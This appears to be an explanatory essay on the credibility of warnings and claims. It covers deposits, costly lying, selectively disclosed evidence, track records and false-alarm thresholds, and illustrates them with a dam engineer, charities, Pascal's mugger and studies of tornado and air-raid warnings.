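A refundable deposit puts more of the cost on liars than a fee does. Suppose the mayor takes $1,000 with each alarm and returns it unless an inspection shows the alarm to be false. If inspections expose 60 per cent of false alarms, a burglar who raises one expects to lose $600, which is more than the $500 he would steal. If inspections wrongly reject 2 per cent of true alarms, an honest caller expects to lose only $20. With a fee, the mayor would have to charge the honest caller more than $500 to deter the burglar.

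The deposit also discourages people who aren't sure of their facts, which is useful if they are guessing. It can do harm when the danger is real but unlikely. An engineer may have found a crack that gives the dam a 10 per cent chance of bursting and killing 1,000 people. The mayor would want to know, but if the engineer loses his deposit whenever the dam holds, he expects to lose $900 by telling her. If she lowers the water and that saves the dam, his warning will look like a false alarm. She should make the refund depend on whether the crack exists, since an inspector can check that.

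Nobody can check a mugger's claim about people in another universe, so a deposit can't help us distinguish an honest mugger from a liar. If he gets the deposit back unless someone proves him wrong, he loses no money. If he gets it back only by proving himself right, he always loses it, which is equivalent to burning the money.

A fine for false alarms works like a deposit, except that the caller doesn't have to pay in advance. This helps honest people with no savings, but a stranger can disappear before anyone collects the fine, and it doesn't deter someone who has no money to pay it. A caller who expects to deal with the receiver again may instead be deterred by the risk to his reputation.

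### Inflated claims

People may also dislike lying, or need time and effort to do it well. *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) gives an example in which this makes a claim credible. The claim has a one-in-three chance of being true, and the receiver acts only if she thinks it at least 50 per cent likely. The sender gains 1 if she acts, whether or not the claim is true. If he can deceive her freely, she ignores him. But if misleading her hurts him by as much as he distorts her credence, a lie that raises it from 0 to 100 per cent hurts him by 1. This cancels his gain, so he has no reason to lie. He is better off than if he could deceive her freely, because she now acts whenever the claim is true.

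In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) model a sender whose cost of lying depends on the gap between his claim and the truth. Like the engineer, he is biased upwards, and the true number has no upper limit. They find an equilibrium in which he always exaggerates, but a receiver who understands his incentives always works out the truth.

In one of their examples, lying harms the sender by k times the square of his exaggeration. If his bias is 50 people and k is one half, he tells the truth when nobody is in danger, says 69 when about 19 people are, and says 461 when about 362 are. For larger numbers, his exaggeration approaches 100, his bias divided by k. The mayor subtracts the exaggeration and moves the right number of people. If he told the truth, she would still subtract and move too few. If he exaggerated by more than 100, each extra person he claimed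 would hurt his conscience more than the larger evacuation would benefit him.

A sender with less conscience suffers more from lying in this equilibrium. If k were a tenth as large, his exaggeration would approach 1,000 instead of 100, and for very large numbers he would suffer about ten times as much. The mayor also has to know his bias and his k to infer the true number. If she doesn't know which of these two values k takes, a claim of 1,100 could mean that 1,000 people are in danger, if k is the larger value, or only about 430, if it is the smaller.

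Credulous listeners can have the same effect as a conscience. Suppose a charity writes to many donors, 5 per cent of whom believe every word. Its fundraiser knows that 100 lives are at stake, but he wants the average donor to respond as if there were 150. In the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues describe, he claims 1,100. The credulous donors respond to that figure, the others subtract 1,000 and respond to the true one, and the average is 150. His exaggeration equals his bias, here 50 lives, divided by the credulous share, so he deceives each credulous donor more when that share is smaller. If it were only 1 per cent, he would claim 5,100.

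If he writes to just one donor, who has a 5 per cent chance of being credulous, he may exaggerate by the same amount, but he no longer gets the response he wants. An informed donor responds less than he would like, and a credulous one far more. This restrains him only because he would regret an excessive response. A mugger would not regret it, so credulous victims only give him more people to rob. A dislike of lying can restrain a mugger, if he has one.

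### When the numbers run out

These equilibria require that the sender can always claim a larger number. Kartik and colleagues note that if credulous listeners refuse to believe anything above some level, the effect is the same as an upper limit on the truth. Kartik shows that with such a limit, the sender can't always reveal the truth, however much he dislikes lying, because he has to exaggerate and eventually reaches the highest possible claim.

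The valley has only 1,000 residents. With a bias of 50 and k of one half, the engineer exaggerates by up to 100 when fewer than about 880 people are in danger, but the mayor can still work out the true number from his claim. Above that point, he always says 1,000, and she moves about 940 people. Her typical error over all cases is about 12 people, so she does better to listen to him than to let him decide, which was the better choice when he could exaggerate without penalty.

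The top claim becomes vaguer as lying becomes easier or the sender's bias grows. If k is 0.1 and the engineer wants 400 more people moved than are in danger, he says 1,000 are in danger even when nobody is, so the mayor learns nothing from him and moves 500 people every time.

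## What follows from evidence that the sender has selected?

The engineer may offer evidence as well as a deposit. Suppose he tests the wall of the dam, and the mayor can see that his results are genuine. He can't invent a result, as the adversaries behind the belief cap could, but he can choose which results she sees. Selected evidence is true evidence that a sender picks from a larger set because it favours his case.

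His test gives an alarm 50 per cent of the time if the dam is failing and 5 per cent of the time if it is not. If he runs it once and gets an alarm, the likelihood ratio is 10. Suppose instead that he runs it 20 times but has time to show her only one result, and he picks an alarm if he has one. If the dam is failing, he will almost certainly have an alarm to show. If it is not, he will still have at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

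The mayor sees the same genuine alarm however many tests the sender ran. But to apply Bayes' rule, she needs the probability that she would see that alarm given how he chose it, and this depends on the number of tests.

| Tests he ran | Likelihood ratio of the one alarm he shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1.1 |

If she picked one of the 20 results herself without knowing what they were, and it was an alarm, the ratio would be 10 again.

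### Why he would show everything

The figure of 1.6 assumes that the engineer could show only one result. If he could have shown all 20 results but showed only one alarm, the mayor should conclude that the other 19 tests were quiet. A failing dam would produce ten alarms on average, and a sound one is about 20,000 times more likely to produce exactly one, so showing only one alarm is strong evidence that the dam is safe.

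In 1981 the economists Grossman and Milgrom each showed how far this reasoning goes. Suppose the engineer has surveyed the valley and knows how many people are in danger, while the mayor considers every number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. He can show her the survey or say nothing, and he wants as many people moved as possible. If engineers always said nothing, she would move 500 people, so an engineer whose survey found more than 500 would show it. Silence would then mean a number below 500, and she would move only 250. Engineers who found more than 250 would then show their surveys too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until she treats silence as proof that nobody is in danger.

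*A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu 2022) proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if the sender can prove anything that is true, always wants a larger response, and faces a receiver with diminishing marginal utility. The receiver must also know that the sender has the evidence.

### An excuse for silence

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) dropped that last condition. If the engineer might not have done a survey, he can hide a disappointing one by keeping quiet, because the mayor can't distinguish him from an engineer who did no survey.

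If there is a 50 per cent chance that the engineer has a survey, she moves 414 people when he says nothing, and he shows her only surveys that found more than 414 in danger. Both numbers fall to 240 if she is 90 per cent sure he has one, and are still 91 if she is 99 per cent sure. Her suspicion hurts him most when he really has no survey, because 500 people are then in danger on average, but she moves fewer the surer she is that he is hiding something.

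The receiver may also not know how much evidence the sender has. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies senders with large datasets who can delete any observations they like. Suppose sensors in the wall give alarms in half their readings if the dam is failing and in one reading in 20 if it is sound. An engineer with 1,000 readings from a sound dam has about 50 alarms. If he deletes 900 of the quiet readings, he is left with 100 readings, about half of them alarms. An honest engineer with a failing dam and only 100 readings would report the same thing. The mayor can't tell the two apart, so she has to believe the honest engineer less than his evidence warrants.

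An honest sender can escape suspicion by having more data than a cheat could imitate. If nobody could have collected more than 10,000 readings, a cheat could have about 500 alarms at most, so 1,200 readings with 600 alarms would show that the sender isn't cheating. Gao finds that the less uncertain the receiver is about how much data the sender has, the less he can mislead her, and that she learns everything as her uncertainty approaches zero.

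Senders may reveal some unfavourable evidence to look honest, as they do in a model by Dziuda described in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019). According to Gao, they do this because some senders really are honest and would reveal it anyway. A fundraiser who volunteers the story of a failed project may be honest, or may be copying those who are.

### What could he have shown if it were true?

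The receiver of an alarm can ask what evidence a sender with a real emergency would have had. Suppose nine in ten engineers who found a dangerous crack could photograph it and would show the mayor the photograph, and nobody can photograph a crack that doesn't exist. A missing photograph then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. If the engineer's word alone had a ratio of 20, like the stranger's in the earlier example, the missing photograph would reduce it to 2. If instead most such cracks are under water and only one engineer in 20 could photograph his, the missing photograph has a ratio of 0.95 and hardly matters.

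Bostrom's mugger does badly on this test. A man with magic powers could presumably make the wallet float easily. Unless he has some reason to hide his powers, his failure to show any is much better evidence against him than the size of his promise.

A liar who expects to be asked for evidence will choose an emergency that would leave no trace. The receiver should therefore expect liars to be more common among people whose stories explain why they have no evidence. Some real emergencies also leave no trace, however, and a person who overheard a threat may have only his own account to offer.

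Evidence can also support one part of a claim and leave the rest as cheap talk. In one of Wu's examples, a job applicant's degree proves that he is skilled, but not whether his skill is in finance or accounting. What he says about his field is only as credible as cheap talk from someone already known to be skilled. Similarly, if a hospital letter proves that the stranger knows of some patients in need, but not how many, he still has the same motive to inflate the number, so the woman with $100 should believe that the patients exist but learn nothing from the number he gives.

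### The highest of ten readings

Alarms are either on or off. Many measurements are not, and then selection can sometimes make evidence better. Suppose the engineer takes k readings of the water pressure and shows the mayor the highest. If F(x) is the probability that a single reading is at most x, then

P(highest of k readings ≤ x) = F(x)^k

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) uses this formula to compare how much she would learn from his highest reading and from one taken at random. Choosing the highest pushes the reading up, which she can correct for if she knows k, but it also changes how widely the reading varies, and she can't correct for that.

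In the table, a random reading always has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 units. The last column shows how far off her correction would be if she thought he took ten readings when he actually took 100.

| Distribution of errors | Average excess of the highest of ten | Typical error once she subtracts it | Overestimate if he took 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Gumbel | 18 | 10 | 18 |
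| Exponential | 19 | 12 | 23 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 17 | 23 | 39 |

With normal errors, very high readings are so rare that the highest of ten nearly always falls in a narrow band, and she learns more from it than from a random reading. With exponential errors, she learns less from the highest reading than from a random one. Selection neither helps nor harms with Gumbel errors, which are the boundary between the two cases, because raising the Gumbel formula, F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), to the power k gives F(x − log k), the same curve moved to the right. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, for a single reading, more selection helps in every decision of a broad class if −log F is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards, and harms if it is log-convex. Their theorem assumes tails no heavier than the exponential's, so it doesn't cover the Pareto row, but that row follows the same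 pattern.

As k grows, the mayor eventually learns the exact truth if errors are normally distributed. If they are logistic, with slightly heavier tails, she keeps learning more but never learns everything. Both results require that there be no top score that everyone can reach. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) proves that when each piece of evidence can take only finitely many values, the receiver learns nothing in the limit, because a sender with enough pieces to choose from can always find one with the best value. The engineer's alarms were evidence with finitely many values.

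Estimates of enormous stakes probably belong near the bottom of the table. Someone who multiplies several uncertain numbers can easily overshoot by a factor of 100, and the highest of ten such estimates may be far off even after a correction for selection. The last column is even worse if the receiver has to guess how many estimates the sender made.

Sometimes the sender would also prefer not to choose. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a proposer who selects a policy from a basket and a responder who has to tell policies that benefit them both from those that harm her. The paper shows that if the responder is bad enough at telling them apart, both do better when the proposer picks at random. Similarly, a fundraiser with 30 projects might raise more by describing one drawn at random, provided the donor can see the draw.

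### Arguments found by searching

An advocate can select arguments as well as data. Suppose a listener scores arguments by how persuasive she finds them, and each argument is an independent draw. In this invented example, arguments for false conclusions average 0, those for true conclusions average 1, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If she comes across an argument that scores 2, the likelihood ratio is about 4.5 in favour of its conclusion.

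If an advocate considered ten arguments and gave her the best, the same score of 2 has a ratio of only about 1.2. If he considered 20, the ratio is about 0.26, and she should become less confident of his conclusion than she was before he spoke. The best of 20 arguments averages about 2.9 for a true conclusion and 1.9 for a false one, so a score of 2 is closer to what she would expect if the conclusion were false. If he had planned to keep looking until he found an argument that scored 2, finding one is no evidence at all, but how long it took him would be evidence.

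A persuasive case is usually weaker evidence if someone searched hard for it than if the listener came across it by chance. But few people come across arguments purely by chance, because others repeat the persuasive ones. A famous argument for an enormous stake has therefore already gone through a good deal of selection for persuasiveness.

Selection by the sender doesn't matter if the recipient can check the argument completely. A valid proof establishes its conclusion even if its author tried a thousand others first, because false statements have no valid proofs. Selection weakens an argument only to the extent that the recipient might find a bad one convincing.

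### How hard did he look?

Someone determined not to believe a claim can always say that the sender must have hidden the evidence against it. Yudkowsky's Muggles could dismiss the engineer's alarms this way, no matter how many he produced. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a version of this problem in a trial, where each side can question the other to persuade the court that its opponent withheld relevant evidence. They find that without safeguards, this questioning makes the court's decisions worse.

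Anyone who objects that the evidence was selected needs to estimate how hard the sender searched. Suppose the engineer ran k yes-or-no tests and showed one alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most k times the chance from a single test, so selection can't reduce the likelihood ratio by more than a factor of k. It could reduce a ratio of 10,000 to 10 only if he had run at least 1,000 tests, and a sceptic who says he did should be able to explain how he had time to run them. Someone can look through a thousand news stories in a day, but drilling into a dam wall a thousand times would take years.

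The mayor doesn't need to know exactly how many tests the sender ran. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that he ran 20 and that otherwise he ran one, his alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 5. If the chance is one in two, the ratio is about 2.2. Even the one-in-ten suspicion halves the ratio she would use if she knew he had run one test, but it doesn't justify ignoring him.

### Do people correct for selection?

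Farina and colleagues tested this with 414 students. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Balls marked A made up 45 per cent of the red urn and 10 per cent of the yellow one, and the rest had lower grades. A sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to a receiver. The receiver then stated how likely she thought it was that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher the probability she stated.

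When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers said 82 per cent on average, which was the right answer. When he could choose one ball from 50, they said 64 per cent. If every sender had shown his best ball, an A would have been almost no evidence and the right answer would have been about 50 per cent, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99 per cent of the time.

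When senders could show three balls out of 50, about one in six showed good balls when the urn was red but often showed bad ones when it was yellow, and earned less as a result. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. Given how senders actually behaved, and comparing messages with the same average grade, receivers should have responded to a choice from 50 balls by lowering their estimates by 26 points when the sender showed one ball and by 43 when he showed three. They lowered them by 17 and 28 points, about two-thirds as much.

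An average like this may hide large differences between people. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had participants estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess and left out some or all of the others. Someone who guessed "above" might see 130, 110, 150 and 110, which average 125. But the two missing numbers must be below 100 and would average 70 in expectation, so the best estimate is about 107. Among participants who followed a stable rule, 87 per cent either corrected exactly for the missing numbers or ignored them completely.

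People also infer too little from what a sender leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports that senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one expected receivers to be more sceptical about whatever they left out, and so revealed more bad news, but receivers did not become more sceptical. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of the same error among people who learned about investments from others' results.

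People seem to neglect missing evidence partly because it never comes to mind. When Enke added a simple reminder about the numbers that participants couldn't see, neglect fell by about half. It rose when he made the visible numbers harder to average, even though working out the missing ones was no more difficult. A fundraiser who wants a donor to overlook what he left out may therefore benefit from giving her a complicated report.

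## Can a track record make an alarm believable?

The mayor has so far judged the engineer by a single warning and the evidence that came with it. If he has looked after the dam for 20 years, she can also look at how his earlier warnings turned out. He may have told her that a footpath would flood or a pump would fail, and within days she could see whether he was right. She can't check tonight's claim about the dam in time, so she has to decide how much his record on smaller matters should count.

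### Friend or enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives she doesn't know. The sender may be a friend, who wants what is best for her, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and she can learn which only from his behavior. A sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so an enemy has a reason to act like a friend until he is ready to exploit the trust he has built.

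A simplified version with two reports shows when that time comes. Suppose a small amount, s, is at stake in the first and a larger amount, L, in the second. The mayor gains the amount at stake if she follows a true report and loses it if she follows a false one. If she ignores the report, she has to guess, and on average she gains nothing. An enemy gains whatever she loses. She thinks the engineer is more likely to be a friend than an enemy, so she will follow his reports unless she catches him in a lie.

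An enemy who lies about the first matter gains s, but she then ignores him, so s is all he gets. If he tells the truth first and lies second, he gets L − s. Waiting is therefore better for him if

L > 2s

He tells the truth about the small matter whenever the next one is more than twice as large.

If he reports on a long series of matters, he lies when twice the current stake exceeds what his credibility is worth to him in the future. Suppose one matter comes up each month, with a 99 per cent chance that its stake is 1 and a 1 per cent chance that it is 1,000, and he has a 1 per cent chance each month of losing his job. If he saves his lie for a large matter, his credibility is worth about 450 to him. He therefore tells the truth about every matter worth 1, perhaps for years, and lies about the first one worth 1,000.

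### What a thousand small truths are worth

If enemies always tell the truth about small matters, an enemy is as likely as a friend to make a true report about one. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the ratios for a thousand of them still gives 1. If the mayor was 60 per cent confident at the start that the engineer was a friend, she should still be 60 per cent confident after a thousand such reports.

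This depends on enemies being perfectly patient. If every enemy lied about one small matter in 100, and she always found out, only about one enemy in 23,000 would get through a thousand reports without a lie. The engineer's clean record would be very strong evidence that he was a friend. But if one enemy in ten is patient enough never to lie about small matters, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, however long the record. Nearly all the enemies with long clean records would be the patient ones.

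Small truths can do more for a sender whom the mayor distrusts. Suppose her credence that he is a friend starts at 40 per cent, too low for her to follow him on the large matter. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth about the small matter two times in three, and a true report raises her credence to exactly 50 per cent. If an enemy told the truth more often, a true report would leave her below 50 per cent, and she would ignore him later. If he told it less often, a true report would make her trust him fully on the large matter, so he would do better to tell the truth every time. A good record on small matters can therefore raise her trust in a distrusted sender only to the point where she is willing to listen.

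She learns far more from his telling the truth when he could have gained by lying. In the monthly example, an honest report on a matter worth 1,000 would prove that he was a friend. So she should look through his record for the most he could have gained by lying, and give less weight to the record's length.

If a source wants money, its gain from lying is the money it receives. A charity that has spent 500 gifts of $100 as it promised has shown little about what it would do with a million dollars. But its record is relevant when it asks for another $100, even if it now claims that a million lives are at stake instead of ten, provided the larger number doesn't bring in more money.

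The model also assumes that the mayor learns after each matter whether the engineer told the truth. An enemy loses no credibility for a lie that nobody can ever detect, so he has no reason to save it for a large stake. A mugger can lie about people in another universe and still be honest about everything that anyone can check.

A sender's concern for his future credibility can't always replace a binding promise, even when he has no hostile motive. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) consider a sender who advises a series of receivers. The receivers get imperfect evidence of what he knew on each earlier occasion. Best and Quigley compare him with a sender who can commit in advance to a rule for what he will report. Reputation can serve him as well as such a rule only if the best rule for him is an honest one. If he would do best by promising to report every real danger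 and only a few false ones, his reputation can't fully replace the promise.

### Lies that look like mistakes

In these examples, a single lie exposes the enemy because a friend is never wrong. Real advisers, however, can be honest and still make mistakes. In 1992 the economists Bénabou and Laroque studied people with private information who mislead investors in order to trade against them. The investors can't be sure that a false tip was a lie, so a dishonest adviser can manipulate them repeatedly.

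Suppose an honest adviser is right 75 per cent of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reverses one recommendation in ten, so he is right 70 per cent of the time. A wrong recommendation is only 1.2 times as likely to come from him as from an honest adviser. On average, an investor would have to see about 470 recommendations before the record favoured dishonesty by 20 to 1. If honest advisers never made mistakes, his first lie would expose him, on average at about the tenth recommendation. He would also save his lies for the recommendations with the most money at stake.

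Even an endless record may not be enough if the receiver can never check the sender's messages against the truth. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022) models a sender who gets a long series of private signals, each with a known chance of being right, and sends a message after each one. Suppose the engineer takes a reading every day that has a 75 per cent chance of showing correctly whether the dam has a fault. If there is a fault and he is honest, he will report it on 75 per cent of days. A dishonest engineer who wants the dam rebuilt in any case can ignore his readings and report a fault on a random 75 per cent of days. However long the town listens, it can't tell whether the dam has a fault or the engineer is dishonest.

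Cheng and Hsiaw call this doublespeak, meaning false reports whose long-run pattern could have come from an honest sender. Their formulas imply a simple limit on what the town can learn. Let λ be a resident's initial credence that the engineer is honest. If the dam has a fault, both kinds of engineer report one 75 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, only the dishonest kind does, and the chance of having that kind is 1 − λ. The whole endless series of reports therefore has a likelihood ratio of

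1 / (1 − λ)

If a resident is 90 per cent sure that he is honest, the ratio is 10. If she first thought a fault 10 per cent likely, she now thinks it about 53 per cent likely. A single message from an engineer who knew the truth would have raised her estimate to the same figure.

A liar who merely exaggerates does worse. Suppose he reports a fault whenever his reading shows one, and half the time when it doesn't. He will report a fault 87.5 per cent of the time if the dam has one and 62.5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. An honest engineer would not report faults at either rate, so residents who understand how each kind of engineer behaves eventually learn both that he is dishonest and whether the dam has a fault.

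A sender who wants people to be wrong can instead report the opposite of every reading. When 75 per cent of the reports mention a fault, either the sender is honest and there is a fault, or he is malicious and there is none. Residents who think he is probably honest become more worried, and those who think he is probably malicious become less worried, so the same record increases their disagreement. This equilibrium exists only if, among other conditions, more residents trust him than distrust him. When dishonest senders are common enough, residents can be worse off than if they had ignored all the reports.

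Cheng and Hsiaw also consider senders who care about their reputation as well as what receivers do. More kinds of sender then tell the truth, and fewer reverse it. But some senders care too little about reputation to be honest, but enough that they won't imitate honest people. Then neither the honest nor the doublespeak equilibrium exists, and receivers may learn less than they would if senders didn't care about reputation.

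### Honest people who keep quiet

Concern for their reputation can also silence people who don't want to mislead. Suppose that one dam in ten is in danger, and that half of all engineers are honest while the other half are alarmists who always report a danger. If an honest engineer reports a danger, the mayor's confidence that he is honest drops from 50 to about 9 per cent, because most such reports come from alarmists. If he says the dam is safe, she becomes certain that he is honest. He may therefore decide not to mention a small leak, so that she will believe him about a large one next year.

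*Political Correctness* (2001), by the economist Stephen Morris, models an adviser who has the same interests as the person he advises but avoids saying anything that a biased adviser would also say. If he cares enough about the future, his advice today conveys nothing. The mayor should therefore be careful about what she infers from a spotless record. An engineer who has never raised a false alarm may have excellent judgement, or he may have kept quiet about real dangers.

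She can reduce the problem by checking his warnings soon afterwards. If she inspects the small leak the next morning and finds it is real, her credence that he is honest rises from 9 back to 50 per cent, because an honest engineer and an alarmist would both have reported it. The warning then harms his reputation less, but he still has some reason to keep quiet, since calling the dam safe would have made her certain that he was honest.

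### A new name

All of this requires that a sender who loses his reputation can't easily get another. In the example with two matters, the enemy told the truth about the small one because a lie would have ended his chance at the large one. If he can return the next day under another name, and the mayor trusts newcomers as she trusted him, he gains s from the first lie and L from the second, so he has no reason to tell the truth about either matter.

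The mayor then has to trust newcomers less. Suppose 100 honest people join a website where strangers appeal for money, and one swindler opens 900 accounts. Only one new account in ten belongs to an honest person, even though 100 of the 101 people are honest. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) argues that when new identities cost nothing, newcomers have to earn trust by accepting poor treatment at first, and the honest ones suffer along with the rest. A deposit for each new account would discourage the swindler.

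Someone who can contact many people can also manufacture a good record. In a well-known fraud, a swindler writes to 1,024 investors, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall. He writes again only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten rounds, one investor has seen ten correct predictions. If he had written only to her, he would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of achieving this by guessing. Since he wrote to 1,024 people, someone was certain to receive a perfect record, so it is no evidence that he can predict share prices.

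The stranger with the $100 appeal has no track record, and Pascal's mugger offers only his own word that he keeps his promises. Someone without a record may still be honest, and a person who discovers an emergency for the first time has usually never raised an alarm before.

### Why a good detector is usually wrong

In the fable, the boy who cries wolf knows there is no wolf. An engineer who warns the town whenever a failure is likely enough to be worth a warning can raise just as many false alarms without lying.

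Suppose the dam is about to fail on one day in 10,000. A gauge in the wall averages 0 on safe days and 4 on dangerous ones, and its readings are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The engineer has to choose the reading at which he sounds the alarm. The table shows what happens over a million days, of which about 100 are dangerous.

| Alarm sounds above | Dangerous days caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
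|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | about 22,700 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 84 | about 1,350 | 94% |
| 4 | 50 | about 32 | 39% |

The gauge is the same in every row. An engineer who wants to avoid false alarms can choose the bottom row, but he will miss half the failures. If each missed failure kills 1,000 people, and each evacuation does as much harm as a tenth of a death, the total harm is equivalent to about 4,600 deaths in the top row, 16,000 in the middle row and 50,000 in the bottom row. The engineer in the top row does the least harm, even though 99.6 per cent of his alarms are false.

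His false alarms are therefore almost no evidence that he is a liar. If a liar's alarms are always false, each is only about 1.004 times as likely to be false as one from the honest engineer, so 100 false alarms raise the odds that he is lying by a factor of only about 1.5. A correct alarm is much stronger evidence in his favour. Someone who sounded the alarm on random days would be right once in 10,000 alarms, while the honest engineer is right about once in 230, so the honest engineer's alarms are about 43 times as likely to be correct.

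The mayor can still detect a liar by counting alarms. An honest engineer using the lowest threshold would sound about eight a year. If an engineer sounds one every day, either the dam has changed or he isn't using the gauge. The mayor can ask him what threshold he uses and check whether he sounds alarms about as often as that threshold would produce them.

He may also set the threshold lower than she would, because he doesn't have to pay for the evacuation. This makes his alarms less informative without making them dishonest. She can deal with this by asking for a probability as well. If he says there is a 1 in 230 chance that the dam will fail, a night without a failure doesn't prove him wrong, and over many such warnings she can check whether about one in 230 of them comes true.

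US tornado warnings raise the same difficulty. *False alarms and close calls* reports that no tornado followed 76% of warnings nationally in 2003. It questions the common belief that false alarms make people less willing to respond, and argues that the official false-alarm ratio misrepresents how many there are and how skilled the forecasters are.

Forecasters later reduced their false alarms. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the economist Kevin Simmons says that they now use a higher threshold for warnings and that their skill hasn't changed. Because of the higher threshold, they miss more tornadoes and give residents less time to take cover. In *Tornadoes Without Warning*, Ellis, Corey and colleagues (2026) studied what people did when a tornado that forecasters had missed struck Knox County, Tennessee, in August 2023.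 Residents had received several thunderstorm warnings and an earlier notice that tornadoes were possible, but no tornado warning.

### Do people stop listening?

Some of the best evidence that they do comes from tornado deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and his fellow economist Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent. They also found that false alarms and the length of notice had effects of about the same size, so forecasters couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes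 to reduce false alarms.

This study didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning, so areas with many false alarms might have more deaths for some other reason that the comparison missed. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, looked at behaviour more directly by telephoning 804 people within a few weeks of 17 storms and asking what they had done. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18 per cent lower.

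The residents didn't seem to know that their warnings were unreliable. Almost two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of frequency from 1 to 10, although more than half the warnings in most of the areas were false alarms. The official false alarm ratio predicted what residents did, but their own ratings didn't. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result, and the sample gives further reason for it. Only 11 per cent of the people they tried to reach took part. The residents also came from only 17 counties, so there were at most 17 different ratios to compare, and a few unusual counties might account for the finding.

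Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents thought on average that 39 per cent of their tornado warnings were false, but the real figure for their counties was about 88 per cent. Neither the real share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether respondents said they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude, and 58 per cent agreed they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions.

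Respondents probably overstated their willingness to heed the next warning, since that is easy to promise in a survey. The counties' false-alarm rates also differed too little to provide a strong test. About 30 per cent of the respondents lived where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, and few lived where warnings were reliable.

An experiment can vary the false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that false alarms had a significant but moderate effect on their decisions. But Lim and colleagues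 cite the experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because lowering the false-alarm ratio didn't significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions could be right if only large differences in false alarms matter.

On balance, this evidence suggests that the cry-wolf effect is real but much weaker than in the fable. The researcher Trujillo-Falcón told NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026) that the effect is smaller than one would expect. His team's work suggests that people tire of repetitive or ineffective warnings, and that frequency alone isn't necessarily the cause.

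Why an alarm was false may also matter. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35 per cent described an unjustified warning that came from a mistake, false information or a lie. About 7 per cent thought of a test or a broken siren. These definitions didn't predict who took protective action, but the study wasn't designed to explain them.

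In Carnation, a Washington State town below the Tolt dam, false alarms from a broken siren have undermined trust in it. One resident told Nautilus that after so many false alarms, she would wait to find out whether the next one was real. She is right to trust the siren less, because an alarm set off by faulty wiring is no evidence of danger at the dam, unlike one from an engineer who raises the alarm even when a failure seems unlikely. But waiting could still be fatal if the water arrived before she found out.

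People may also respond less because they have learned how small the danger is. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study how civilians reacted to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. According to an earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, people sought shelter quickly after an alert, but this response weakened over time. Frontliner's *Getting used to war* (2026) reports that more Ukrainians now sleep through night attacks or put off going to the shelter. They may do this without thinking that anyone is lying. An alert can be accurate for a whole region while the risk to any one household is tiny, and people who have sat through hundreds of alerts know how disruptive each trip to the shelter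 is.

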